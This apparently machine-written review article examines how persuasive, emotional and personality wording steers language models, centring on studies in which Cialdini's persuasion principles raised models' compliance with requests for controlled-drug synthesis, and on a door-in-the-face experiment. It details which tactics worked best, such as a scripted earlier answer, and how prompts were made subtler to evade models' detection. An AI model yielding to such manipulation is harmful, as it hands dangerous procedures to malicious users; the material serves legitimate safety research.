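# Persuasion, Emotion and Personality Prompts as Ways of Steering Language Models

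## How the wording of a prompt can steer a model, and how the effect is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. Steering a model means changing its behaviour in an intended direction without building a new one, and the easiest way to do that is to choose the words it reads. Some words in a prompt describe the task. Others address the model as if it were a person. They may invoke an expert, offer praise, plead, mention a deadline, or tell the model that it is outgoing. Social psychologists have studied how such words affect people for more than a century. Researchers now run comparable experiments on language models, and find that the same words sometimes change the answer a great deal, sometimes hardly at all, and sometimes in the opposite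 direction.

### From the prompt to the answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words; according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token for Claude comes to about 3.5 English characters. The model always receives more than the user's last message. Its context window, the stretch of text it can draw on at one time, also holds the system prompt (standing instructions that whoever runs the service places before the conversation), the earlier turns with the model's own replies among them, and any documents or worked examples that someone has added. From that whole sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the sequence, and runs the computation again. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, write the step as

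w_t = f(c, w_1 … w_(t−1))

where c is the context, the w's are the tokens of the answer so far, and f is the model. A setting called temperature governs the draw: a low temperature keeps to the most probable tokens, a high one lets in rarer ones. Identical inputs can give different outputs even at temperature zero, as Anthropic warns its customers, so a single reply is only one sample of what the model might have written.

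Nothing in this procedure sets apart the words that carry the task from the words around them. "Please" goes through the same layers of computation as the sum that follows it. Each layer turns the text into fresh lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and the last list fixes the probabilities of the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared pairs of prompts with the same meaning. If h₀ and h₁ are the activations that the two wordings produce, then the log probability π of an answer token y changes by approximately

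log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The first factor on the right is how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the activations, and the second is the gap between the two wordings. This gap grew across the layers of the language models, whereas an image classifier tends to bring pictures of the same kind closer together. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, it grew from almost nothing to about 70. A large gap allows the answers to differ but doesn't prove that they do. Liu and Chu found better evidence by forcing the gap to zero at a chosen layer, which shrank the effect of rewording. None of their models had more than four billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems have.

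Large models can be much steadier, at least when a question has a definite answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models kept an accuracy of 97 to 99% on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, whether they received no prompt, an expert persona or a fixed answer format. Wording can matter more when several answers are almost equally good. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models ranking borderline genes from one fixed table. Two prompts that differed only slightly in emphasis gave some models very different top-20 lists, although each prompt produced nearly the same list every time it was run. Stable answers to one prompt therefore don't guarantee similar answers when the prompt is reworded.

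The usual explanation for why social wording pushes a model in a particular direction is its training. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours and answer an angry letter differently from a friendly one. To predict that writing well, the model has to learn these patterns. Developers then train it further to play a helpful assistant, partly on people's ratings of its answers, which may reward it for responding to social cues as a polite person would. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) call this the most plausible account but admit that they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models.

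On this account, the wording of a prompt can affect a model's replies even if the model doesn't feel or believe anything. The effect is measured as a change in how often certain replies follow a given wording, so the compliance figures would be the same whether or not models have subjective experience. Meincke and colleagues hold that they don't, while Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) leaves the question open.

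### Input, weights and activations

People can change a model's behaviour at three places. The first is the input, which includes the user's message, the system prompt and any examples of the desired answer. Anyone who can use a deployed model can write input to it. A developer who builds a product on the model usually controls the system prompt as well, and the company that made the model ranks above both users and developers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which some rules cannot be overridden by developers or users. Among the rules that can be overridden, those on tone and style may yield to implicit cues in the conversation, such as a friendly message, but those on truthfulness and objectivity should yield only to an explicit instruction.

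A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and fine-tuning changes them through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer shows the model examples of the wanted behaviour to make those answers more likely. A variant called direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The trainer often leaves the original weights alone and trains only a small set of added ones. The seller of a closed model decides whether users can fine-tune it. Google offers fine-tuning for some Gemini models (*Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*). Anthropic does not currently offer it through the Claude interface. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a user needs only the hardware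 and the data to fine-tune it.

Activations exist only while the model runs. Activation steering, also called vector injection, adds a vector to them at one or more layers:

h′ = h + αv, where v = mean(A⁺) − mean(A⁻)

Here h is the original activation and α is the strength. To obtain v, the researcher runs two contrasting sets of texts through the model, such as first-person statements by sociable people and by reserved ones, records their activations A⁺ and A⁻, and subtracts the average of A⁻ from the average of A⁺. If an activation had only two numbers, and the sociable texts averaged (3, 1) and the reserved ones (1, 1), then v would be (2, 0). With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 4) would become (3, 4). A negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

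The strength has no natural unit, so it is hard to compare between studies. Banayeeanzade and colleagues divide v by its length before multiplying it by the strength. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, use 500 statements for a trait and 500 against it, then halve the difference between the two sets' averages, so that a strength of 1 covers the distance from the midpoint to either average. Setting the strength too high ruins the model's prose.

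Injection changes a model's activations directly, whereas a prompt changes them only through its words. Injection requires write access to the running model, which the developer of a closed service has but its customers don't. Anthropic has injected vectors for emotion concepts such as calm and desperation into its own Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside researchers do the same work on open-weight models, so most of the evidence about activations comes from different models than the evidence about the products people use.

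### Persuasion, emotion and personality in a prompt

Prompts that draw on psychology fall roughly into three families. One is persuasion, which gives the model a social reason to do as asked. The standard list of seven persuasion principles comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who took part in the study by Meincke and colleagues. The examples below are invented and harmless.

| Principle | How it works on people | Example in a prompt |
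|---|---|---|
| Authority | They defer to credible experts and officials | "My history professor asks for a one-line summary." |
| Commitment | They act in keeping with what they have already done or said | A request for one title, and after the answer a request for twenty |
| Liking | They help those they like, and praise makes for liking | "You explain things so clearly. What is a sonnet?" |
| Reciprocity | They return favours | "I typed out these notes for you. Would you tidy them?" |
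| Scarcity | They value what is rare or about to run out | "I have five minutes left. Which paragraph should I cut?" |
| Social proof | They look at what others like them do | "Most of my classmates ask for an outline first. May I have one?" |
| Unity | They favour those who share an identity with them | "We are on the same team here. Would you check my figures?" |

Emotional and tonal framings change the tone of a request without changing the reasons given for it. They use courtesy, rudeness, pleading, threats or an offer of payment. An example is "This talk means a great deal to me, so please check the spelling." Personality framings describe a character for the model to adopt ("You are a talkative, sociable person. Suggest a plan for Saturday"), and questionnaire framings ask the model to answer items from a personality test. Most of this work uses the Big Five, which describes personality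 by five traits: openness (curiosity and a taste for the new), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress).

These families of prompts overlap. Praise is both a persuasion technique and a matter of tone, and a deadline can appeal to scarcity or simply give information. One sentence also can't represent a whole persuasion principle, because Meincke and colleagues found that the size of an effect varied substantially with how they worded the principle.

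### The comparison

The basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of conversations in which the model does what the prompt asked. This rate means little without a comparison, such as a matched control, which is a prompt of similar length, tone and context that leaves out the technique under test. In the authority test of Meincke and colleagues, both versions of the prompt place Marie Curie and an unknown woman near the reader, but the unknown woman asks the question in the control and Curie asks it in the test version. Because Curie's name appears in both, its presence alone cannot explain a difference in compliance. The lift is the compliance rate with the technique minus the rate in the comparison condition, in percentage points.

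Another common comparison is the direct request, where the conversation contains only the target request. The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a technique in which the user first asks for something large, is refused, and then asks for less. Claude Haiku 4.5 granted the smaller request in 13.8% of conversations that used this technique, 0.3% of those that opened with a harmless factual question, and 29.8% of those that made the request directly. The technique therefore has a lift of 13.5 points over the harmless opening, but its rate is 16 points below that of the direct request. Someone deciding whether to use the technique needs the comparison with the direct request.

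When the outcome is an opinion rather than a refusal, researchers can measure the probability of an answer before and after the intervention. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) does this for moral judgements. It also includes a control prompt that restates the model's earlier answer without arguing against it, so that the effect of an argument can be distinguished from the effect of repeating the answer.

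Some studies report an odds ratio instead of a lift. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rise in compliance from 20% to 30% takes the odds from 0.25 to about 0.43, a ratio of 1.71. A rise from 1% to 11% is also ten points, but its ratio is above 12 because the starting odds are so low. Readers therefore need the baseline to tell how large a change an odds ratio represents. A review that Jordan cites puts the effect on people of asking for too much first at 1.46, which would raise compliance from 20% to about 27%, or from 50% to about 59%.

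### How many conversations are enough

Suppose that a model agrees to a request in two conversations out of ten, and in three out of ten when the user adds a compliment. The increase from 20% to 30% comes from a single conversation. If the compliment had no effect and the true rate were 25% with or without it, the model would still agree more often with the compliment in about 40% of such experiments.

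With 100 conversations in each condition and the same rates, the 95% confidence interval for the lift runs from about −2 to 22 points. (If researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.) Zero is still inside. With 300 in each condition the interval runs from about 3 to 17. Researchers can plan for this with a power analysis, which gives the sample needed to detect an effect of a given size with a chosen probability, usually 80%. The formula in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) is

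n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² σ² / Δ²

In this formula, α is the accepted false-alarm rate, not the steering strength. To detect a rise from 20% to 30% with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, Δ is 0.10, and σ² is the sum of the two variances, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.37. The test then needs about 290 conversations per condition. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take almost 1,100.

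Conversations with a model are cheap, and it is tempting to meet the quota by sending one prompt a thousand times. That settles how the model answers that prompt and little else. As *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) points out, repeated queries to the same model are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the count. If the true effect varies from one request to another with variance τ², then with m requests and r repeats of each the variance of the average effect is roughly

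τ²/m + s²/(mr)

where s² is the noise from one repeat to the next. More repeats shrink only the second term. Jordan used 60 requests with ten repeats and found that most of the variation lay between requests. For Haiku 4.5, treating the 600 conversations in each condition as independent would give a margin of about 4.6 points on either side of the estimate. Jordan resampled whole requests instead and got an interval from −25.3 to −6.8, about twice as wide. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, recommend statistical models that separate these sources of variation explicitly.

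With a large enough sample of conversations, even a trivial difference passes the usual test of significance (p < 0.05). *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) therefore favors intervals, which show both the size of an effect and its uncertainty.

### Who scores the answers

Nobody reads 100,000 replies by hand. Researchers give the work to a model judge, a language model that labels each reply, and the judge makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show what the mistakes do to a percentage. They write about correct and incorrect answers, but the algebra holds just as well for compliance and refusal. Let θ be the true compliance rate, q₁ the probability that the judge recognises compliance, and q₀ the probability that it recognises a refusal. The judge will on average report

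p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true rate of 20% appears as 42%, and a true rate of 30% appears as 48%. The baseline more than doubles, and the lift shrinks from ten points to six. Researchers who have people label a sample of the replies can estimate q₀ and q₁ and solve the equation for θ.

Errors that differ between the two conditions do more harm. If a compliment makes the model refuse at greater length and more warmly, the judge may mistake more refusals for help. Suppose true compliance is 20% in both conditions, but q₀ falls from 0.7 to 0.6 when the prompt includes the compliment. The judge then reports 50% compliance with the compliment and 42% without it, a false lift of eight points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one calibration fits every model being compared, and the same caution applies to prompts.

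Measuring the effect therefore includes checking the judge against human raters. Meincke and colleagues, whose judge sorted replies into no, partial and full compliance, report a correlation of about 0.73 with two human raters. Jordan used two judges from companies other than the maker of the model under test, hid the condition from them, and counted a reply as compliance only if both classified it that way. In a check of 100 replies from the screening stage, not the main experiment, a human reader agreed with the judges' joint verdict 91% of the time. A judge that does well at recognising refusals may still do badly on a harder task, such as rating acronyms. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a correlation between judge and human ratings of 0.575 for generated images and 0.156 for invented acronyms, though the human raters did not agree closely with one another either, so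 the judge's errors don't fully account for the low correlations.

### What a model says about itself and what it does

Studies of personality and emotion often involve no request that the model could grant or refuse, so researchers use psychometric instruments, which are standardised tests of psychological attributes. In a self-report questionnaire such as the IPIP-NEO-120, which has 120 items on the Big Five personality traits, the model rates how well each statement describes it, usually from 1 to 5. A behavioural task scores what the model chooses or does. Situational tests lie somewhere between the two, because the model writes what it would do in an imagined situation, such as finding children throwing stones at a tied-up dog, but does not act.

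The difference matters because a prompt can contain the answer to a questionnaire. A model that has just read "you are joyful" only has to repeat the word when asked how it feels. Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B plain instructions to express various emotions, and it then picked the matching label from a list every time. A model judge found the intended emotion in 74.6% of Llama's free-text answers, which included invented memories and endings to ambiguous stories.

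## Seven persuasion principles and requests that models should refuse

Requests that a model should refuse are convenient for testing persuasion because refusals are usually easy to recognise. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) described how persuasive rewording could get a model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania then joined Cialdini in testing all seven of his principles against matched controls, first on one model in 2025 and then on three models in 2026. Compliance rose in both studies, but it is less clear how much of the rise came from persuasion and whether persuading the model achieved more than simply asking.

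### The preliminary study

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without first writing out any reasoning, either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each request and each of the seven principles, they wrote a treatment prompt that used the principle and a matched control. They ran every prompt 1,000 times at the default temperature of 1.0, for a total of 28,000 conversations. GPT-4o mini also judged whether each reply complied, and the researchers checked a smaller sample by hand. Average compliance was 33.3% with the controls and 72.0% with the treatments.

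| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, treatment | Drug, control | Drug, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

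Compliance rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was praise before the drug request, where the control already succeeded in 99.9% of conversations, leaving almost no room for an increase. The model complied in all 2,000 conversations with the commitment treatment, so the odds of compliance have no finite value, and the regression returned a meaningless odds ratio of 103,662. On a web page about the study, Meincke and colleagues write that claims of authority made the model 65% more likely to comply. But the increase was 65 percentage points, from about 18% to 84%, which made compliance more than four times as likely.

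The control results matter as much as the treatment results, because wording without the principle under test could shift compliance about as far as the strongest principle did. The control for commitment was the bare request, which succeeded in 18.8% of conversations for the insult and 0.7% for the drug. The other controls added a few sentences of harmless talk, and their success rates for the drug ranged from 1.0% to 99.9%. Dolan (2026) writes in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that the control prompts simply asked for the forbidden thing, but this is true only of the commitment control. The bare requests succeeded in about 10% of conversations, compared with an average of 33% for all the controls.

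Some of the controls were not neutral. In the authority pair, the control cites a person who knows nothing about AI, and the treatment cites a famous AI developer. In the social-proof pair, the control says that 8% of other models complied, and the treatment says 92%. The lift in such a pair is therefore the difference between the effect of a strong cue and that of a weak or opposite one. If the control discouraged the model from complying, the lift would be positive even if the treatment had no effect.

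### Three reasoning models and six regulated substances

For the main study, Meincke and colleagues dropped the insults and selected substances from the US federal drug schedules and the Drug Enforcement Administration's list of regulated precursor chemicals. They grouped the candidates by pharmacological category and ran a baseline pilot on every candidate. From each category, they chose one substance for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The six were an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor chemical.

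Choosing substances from the middle band leaves room for persuasion to work, but it limits what the results show. The control rate covers only substances that models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, so it doesn't estimate how often models help with regulated drugs in general. The study also doesn't show that persuasion works on a model that always refuses. Even among the six substances, control rates varied widely, with the precursor highest and the opioid and the stimulant lowest.

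The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, so each wrote out its reasoning before answering. The researchers call them frontier models, though each belonged to its maker's smaller and cheaper line. Running every combination 500 times gave 3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500 = 126,000 conversations. Jordan describes the study as preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.

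Newer models often hedge, so a yes-or-no judgement was no longer enough. A reply counted as no compliance if the model refused, partial compliance if it gave some of the procedure but withheld key details, and full compliance if it gave a substantive, specific procedure. According to Dolan, the headline rates cover compliance in some capacity, so they include partial answers. The rate rose from 35.3% to 51.3% in persuasive conversations, but the share that produced a complete procedure could be lower. The scale also measures only how detailed a reply is, so it doesn't show whether the procedure would work.

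The correlation of about 0.73 between the model judge and the two human raters comes from a random sample of only 70 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The correlation would stay high even if the judge were consistently too lenient, because it measures whether the judge and the raters put replies in the same order. The sample also has only about five conversations for each combination of the seven principles and two prompt types, too few to tell whether the judge made more mistakes with the treatments than with the controls.

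The rates below are averages over the three models and six substances, with 18,000 conversations for each principle.

| Principle | What the treatment changed | Control | Treatment | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 |
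| Reciprocity | The user has put more effort into a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A relative asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |

The seven lifts total 110 points, a mean of 15.7, which is consistent with the published 16.0 given rounding. Commitment alone accounts for a third of the total. Without it, the mean falls to 12.3 points.

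Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. All three models received the same kind of contrast for each principle, so a badly matched control could produce a spurious rise in all of them. If only the seven principles are treated as independent, and a rise and a fall are equally likely when persuasion has no effect, all seven would show a rise by chance one time in 128. This is fairly strong evidence that the treatments as a group raised compliance above their controls. Treating all 21 comparisons as independent would give odds of about one in two million, which overstates the evidence.

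It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect. Five hundred repeats make each percentage precise for one prompt about one substance, but the study tested only six substances and essentially one wording of each principle. Averages can also hide very uneven effects. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking was the reader's sister rather than a stranger. The average rise for unity was 22 points.

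### Did persuasion double the odds?

Knowledge at Wharton also states that a persuasive prompt more than doubled the odds of compliance. The pooled rates give a slightly smaller figure:

(0.513 / 0.487) ÷ (0.353 / 0.647) = 1.053 / 0.546 ≈ 1.93

The magazine doesn't show its calculation, but its figure probably comes from a regression that adjusts for the model, the substance or the principle. Such adjustment usually makes an odds ratio larger, even when nothing is wrong with the pooled data. Suppose persuasion doubles the odds of compliance for two substances, one with a baseline of 10% and the other with a baseline of 90%. Their rates rise to about 18% and 95%, so the average rises from 50% to about 56%, which is an odds ratio of only 1.3 rather than 2.

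The published averages show the same pattern. Calculating an odds ratio for each of the seven principles and taking the geometric mean gives about 2.1. In the preliminary study, the pooled ratio was about 5.15, and a regression that adjusted only for the type of request gave 5.25. Differences in method therefore probably explain the discrepancy between 1.9 and "more than double". A reader could more easily be misled by mistaking doubled odds for doubled compliance, since the compliance rate rose by a factor of only 1.45.

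### Why the table is not a ranking

Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the persuasion principles by their lifts. The control rates run from 19% to 57%, so some treatments had more room to raise compliance than others. Unity raised compliance by 22 points and social proof by 19. But social proof started from 57% and removed 19 of the remaining 43 points of refusal, or 44%, while unity started from 23% and removed 22 of 77, or 29%, so social proof did better as a share of the refusals left to remove.

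No choice of scale would fully solve the problem, because each lift also depends on how the prompt words the principle. In the preliminary study, the researchers had also calibrated the prompts separately for each principle to avoid rates near 0% or 100%. Authority had the second-largest average lift in that study, at about 65 points, but only the fourth-largest in the main study. Commitment had the largest in both, but comparing it with the other principles is unfair because its treatment differs from theirs.

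### An earlier answer as a form of commitment

Psychologists call the commitment treatment the foot-in-the-door technique and usually attribute its effect on people to a wish to be consistent. In the Wharton experiments, the control conversation contains only the target request. The treatment conversation adds an earlier exchange in which the model answered an easier request of the same kind, so it also includes a worked example of the model complying.

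Jordan reports separate results for one of the three models, GPT-5 mini, on which the commitment treatment raised the share of replies that were not refusals from 32.7% to 65.8%. The averages over all three models rose from 47% to 83%, so the other two must have averaged about 54% before and 92% after. Jordan describes the earlier compliance as scripted. A model given a ready-made answer under its own name has not committed itself in the ordinary sense, although the text it must continue looks the same as if it had.

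That suggests an explanation that doesn't involve social psychology. Language models readily continue patterns in their context, so a model that has just answered one such question would tend to answer the next. Earlier research that Jordan cites found that hundreds of demonstrations in a prompt could raise compliance with harmful requests, and that gradual escalation from innocent to harmful requests succeeded in 84 to 94% of attempts on average. Both results fit imitation of the context as well as they fit a tendency towards consistency.

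An earlier answer can also lower compliance. Jordan's harmless opening question, which the model answered before it received the target request, did so on all three models in the Wharton study. Compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5% on GPT-5 mini and from 14.2% to 3.7% on Gemini 3 Flash. The target requests in that experiment asked for a negative opinion about institutions, so they are only loosely comparable to requests for drug synthesis. Still, the result makes it unlikely that commitment raises compliance merely because a cooperative exchange came first. The earlier answer probably has to resemble the one the user wants next.

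A better control would include an earlier exchange of the same length and on the same subject, in which the model answered a question it had no reason to refuse. Another version could present the easier answer as a quotation from someone else. If compliance rose just as much in that version, consistency with the model's own earlier behavior would be very unlikely to explain the increase.

### Compared with simply asking

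In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the commitment control is the bare request, which the other pairs lack. Its average success rate was 47%, and the other treatments can be compared with that rate.

Most of the persuasive effect disappears when the treatment prompts are compared with asking outright. The treatments for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity had compliance rates of 35%, 26%, 31% and 45%, all below the rate for asking outright. Their controls were lower still, between 19% and 25%. The scenes and remarks around the request in these prompts seem to have made the models more likely to refuse, and the persuasive element only partly offset this. The six treatments other than commitment averaged 46%, about the same as for the question alone.

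Scarcity and social proof beat the bare request, with 63% and 76%, but so did their controls, with 54% and 57%. The social-proof control was ten points above the bare request, compared with 29 points for the treatment.

The matched comparisons are still valid, and they show that the social cues changed the response. Meincke and colleagues also argue that a malicious user needs no technical skill, because familiar tactics raise compliance across companies' models. Their averages support this conclusion for commitment and social proof, and less strongly for scarcity. For the other four principles, the averages suggest that an untrained user would have done no better by persuading than by just asking. A fuller test would use the bare request as a third condition for every principle and report full compliance separately.

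### Reasoning, and models that notice the tactic

The lift fell from 38.7 points in the preliminary study to 16.0 in the main one, and Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant. But the two studies also used different models, requests, prompts and scoring, and the main study had reasoning switched on throughout. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require running the same model on the same prompts with reasoning on and off.

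Two further experiments in the preliminary study show how much the effect can change without any reasoning. In the first, Meincke and colleagues kept GPT-4o mini but tried requests for three other insults and two other drugs, in 70,000 more conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 22.2% to 50.6%, a gain of 28.4 points, so changing only the requests had reduced the effect by ten points.

In the second they gave all seven requests to GPT-4o, a larger model that also answers without a reasoning stage. Pairing each request with each of the seven principles gave 49 combinations. In 12 of them GPT-4o complied with the control prompt every time, which left no room for an increase, and in ten it never complied with either prompt. Across the remaining 27, compliance rose from 23% to 33%, or 10.4 points before rounding. The other 22 could not raise the average, so the mean increase over all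 49 is at most 10.4 × 27/49, or 5.7 points. For GPT-4o mini the mean increase over the same seven requests was about 31 points, so most of the effect disappeared when one non-reasoning model replaced another.

The researchers also attribute the larger lift in the preliminary study partly to an easier request, the insult. Their figures give this little support. The lift was 39.3 points for the insult and 38.0 for the drug, and the model complied more readily with the drug request to begin with. The requests in the main study may still have been harder, but the difference would lie in the drugs, not the insult. The main study's requests concerned substances from lists of controlled drugs and chemicals, whereas lidocaine is an everyday anaesthetic.

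Reasoning may still matter when it leads a model to notice the tactic. During testing, the models sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning before they answered. One responded to praise by writing, "The user is trying to butter me up." In an interview with Dolan, Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro said that when models detect a tactic, they do the opposite of what it is meant to achieve and compliance falls sharply, but they gave no figures. People react similarly when they realise that someone is trying to manipulate them, as the researchers point out, but training a model to look out for manipulation could produce the same behaviour without the model imitating people.

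The researchers responded by making their prompts subtler, such as by placing a time limit where it would attract less attention. They therefore measured the 16 points using prompts they had adjusted after models detected the tactics in cruder ones, and an ordinary user's flattery might have less effect, or even backfire. Preregistration doesn't remove this kind of selection, because it fixes the analysis but doesn't undo earlier changes to the prompts.

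A visible reply also doesn't always reveal whether the model noticed the tactic. Jordan found no mention of a persuasion or compliance tactic in any of 5,400 replies to another technique, but those were final answers, and the remark about buttering up came from a reasoning trace. It would help to compare compliance rates between conversations where the trace names the tactic and those where it doesn't. This would show only an association, since a model already inclined to refuse may be more likely to look for a reason and name the tactic.

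### The "parahuman" account

Meincke and colleagues call models parahuman, by which they mean that models behave as if they had human motives, without consciousness or experience. Of the two parts of their explanation, human text and human feedback, the preliminary paper spells out the first for each principle. Titles and credentials often come before words of agreement, praise often comes before a favour, and language about dwindling supplies often comes before a decision to act. A model that has learned these sequences should then satisfy

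P(comply | request, social cue) > P(comply | request, neutral wording)

The results agree with this inequality for all seven principles and all three companies' models. But the prediction is fairly weak because it specifies only the direction of the change, and another explanation leads to the same prediction for several of the prompts. A question from a famous scientist may carry less risk than one from a stranger, so a model that had learned to estimate risk would answer it more often even if it did not defer to anyone. Similarly, telling the model that many students ask a question gives it information about how ordinary the question is.

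Separating these accounts requires experiments that hold the information constant and vary only its apparent source. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) does this with advice, and reports that models gave more weight to labels from human experts than to labels from other language models. In the interview with Dolan, Meincke and Shapiro similarly said that a survey of people made models more likely to comply, while a survey of AIs had no effect. This would fit the idea that models have learned whom people listen to. But the social-proof prompts in the preliminary study cited the behaviour of other language models, and they still raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the drug request from 1.0% to 17.5%. Either the newer models differ from the older one, or the effect depends on details of the prompt.

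One also can't assume that feedback from people makes a model more like them. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The further training consistently made behaviour less human-like in every model family, and the gap was wider in newer models. The gap was largest in reasoning and language-processing tasks, so models could still become more responsive to social pressure while becoming less human-like overall.

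To test both parts, researchers would need to give the same prompts to one open-weight model at successive stages of its training. Human text would be enough to explain the persuasion effect if it were already present in the base model, while feedback would be necessary if the effect appeared only after that stage. Base models seldom refuse the way assistants do, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities of agreeing and declining, or use a decision other than refusal.

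The size of the effects also needs explaining. According to the preliminary paper, they were about ten times as large as is typical in social science experiments, whereas a model that imitated people faithfully would presumably show effects of human size. Training on text might exaggerate the link between a cue and an answer, for example because people write more often about persuasion that worked than about persuasion that failed. The large effects could equally arise because models are sensitive to wording in general, as the enormous spread among the control prompts suggests. In that case, social cues would be one kind of influential wording among many, and a study that tested only social cues would make them look special.

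The researchers hope that the same tendencies can also be useful, and that users might get better work from a model by giving it encouragement and candid feedback. Neither study tested this. A model can switch from refusing a request to complying with it, but doing a task well also depends on its ability.

Jordan's paper is the closest thing to a published reply. Jordan treats "parahuman" as a hypothesis and tests it on door-in-the-face, a technique outside the original seven in which the user first asks for too much. The technique works on people, but it raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others. Jordan also argues that any technique's rank depends on how researchers implement it and which models they include. All of these models learned from human writing, so a habit acquired from that writing alone should push them in the same direction. The opposite effects more likely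 come from what each company did to its models afterwards.

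## Asking for too much first: one technique, opposite effects on different models

Cialdini and his colleagues tested the door-in-the-face technique, which involves making an excessive request before the real one, at Arizona State University in 1975. They wanted students to take some young delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they first asked one group to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre two days a week for two years. After refusing, 50.0% of that group agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 16.7% of the students who were asked only about the trip.

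Cialdini attributed the effect to reciprocity. Dropping to a smaller request looks like a concession, so the other person feels obliged to make one in return. Other psychologists have pointed to guilt, or to how much smaller a modest request looks after an outrageous one. Fifty years of experiments haven't settled which explanation is right, but the effect itself has held up. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, put the 1975 requests to people in Cologne and found similar compliance rates.

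The average effect over many experiments is much smaller than the 1975 result, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and people agreeing to the request, and 0.08 between using it and what people then did. If about half of all people comply, the technique raises agreement by roughly 14 percentage points and actual compliance by roughly 8. An earlier review, *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), found no significant effect on behaviour, and *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) found that the technique needs a prosocial cause and a short delay between the two requests.

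### Letting the model refuse

Earlier work on persuading language models had put the whole technique in a single message, with no actual refusal. In August 2026 Jordan tested the full sequence on nine deployed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every conversation ended with a target request for one unfavourable opinion about a class of real institutions. One of the 60 questions asks which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years, and invites just one pick. Jordan sent each target request under four conditions, with identical wording.

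| Condition | What comes before the target request |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing |
| Related refusal (the technique) | A request to rank every advertising agency on the same point, call the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagrees a fool or brainwashed |
| Harmless question | A factual question about the services that advertising agencies offer |
| Unrelated refusal | The oversized request from a question on a different topic |

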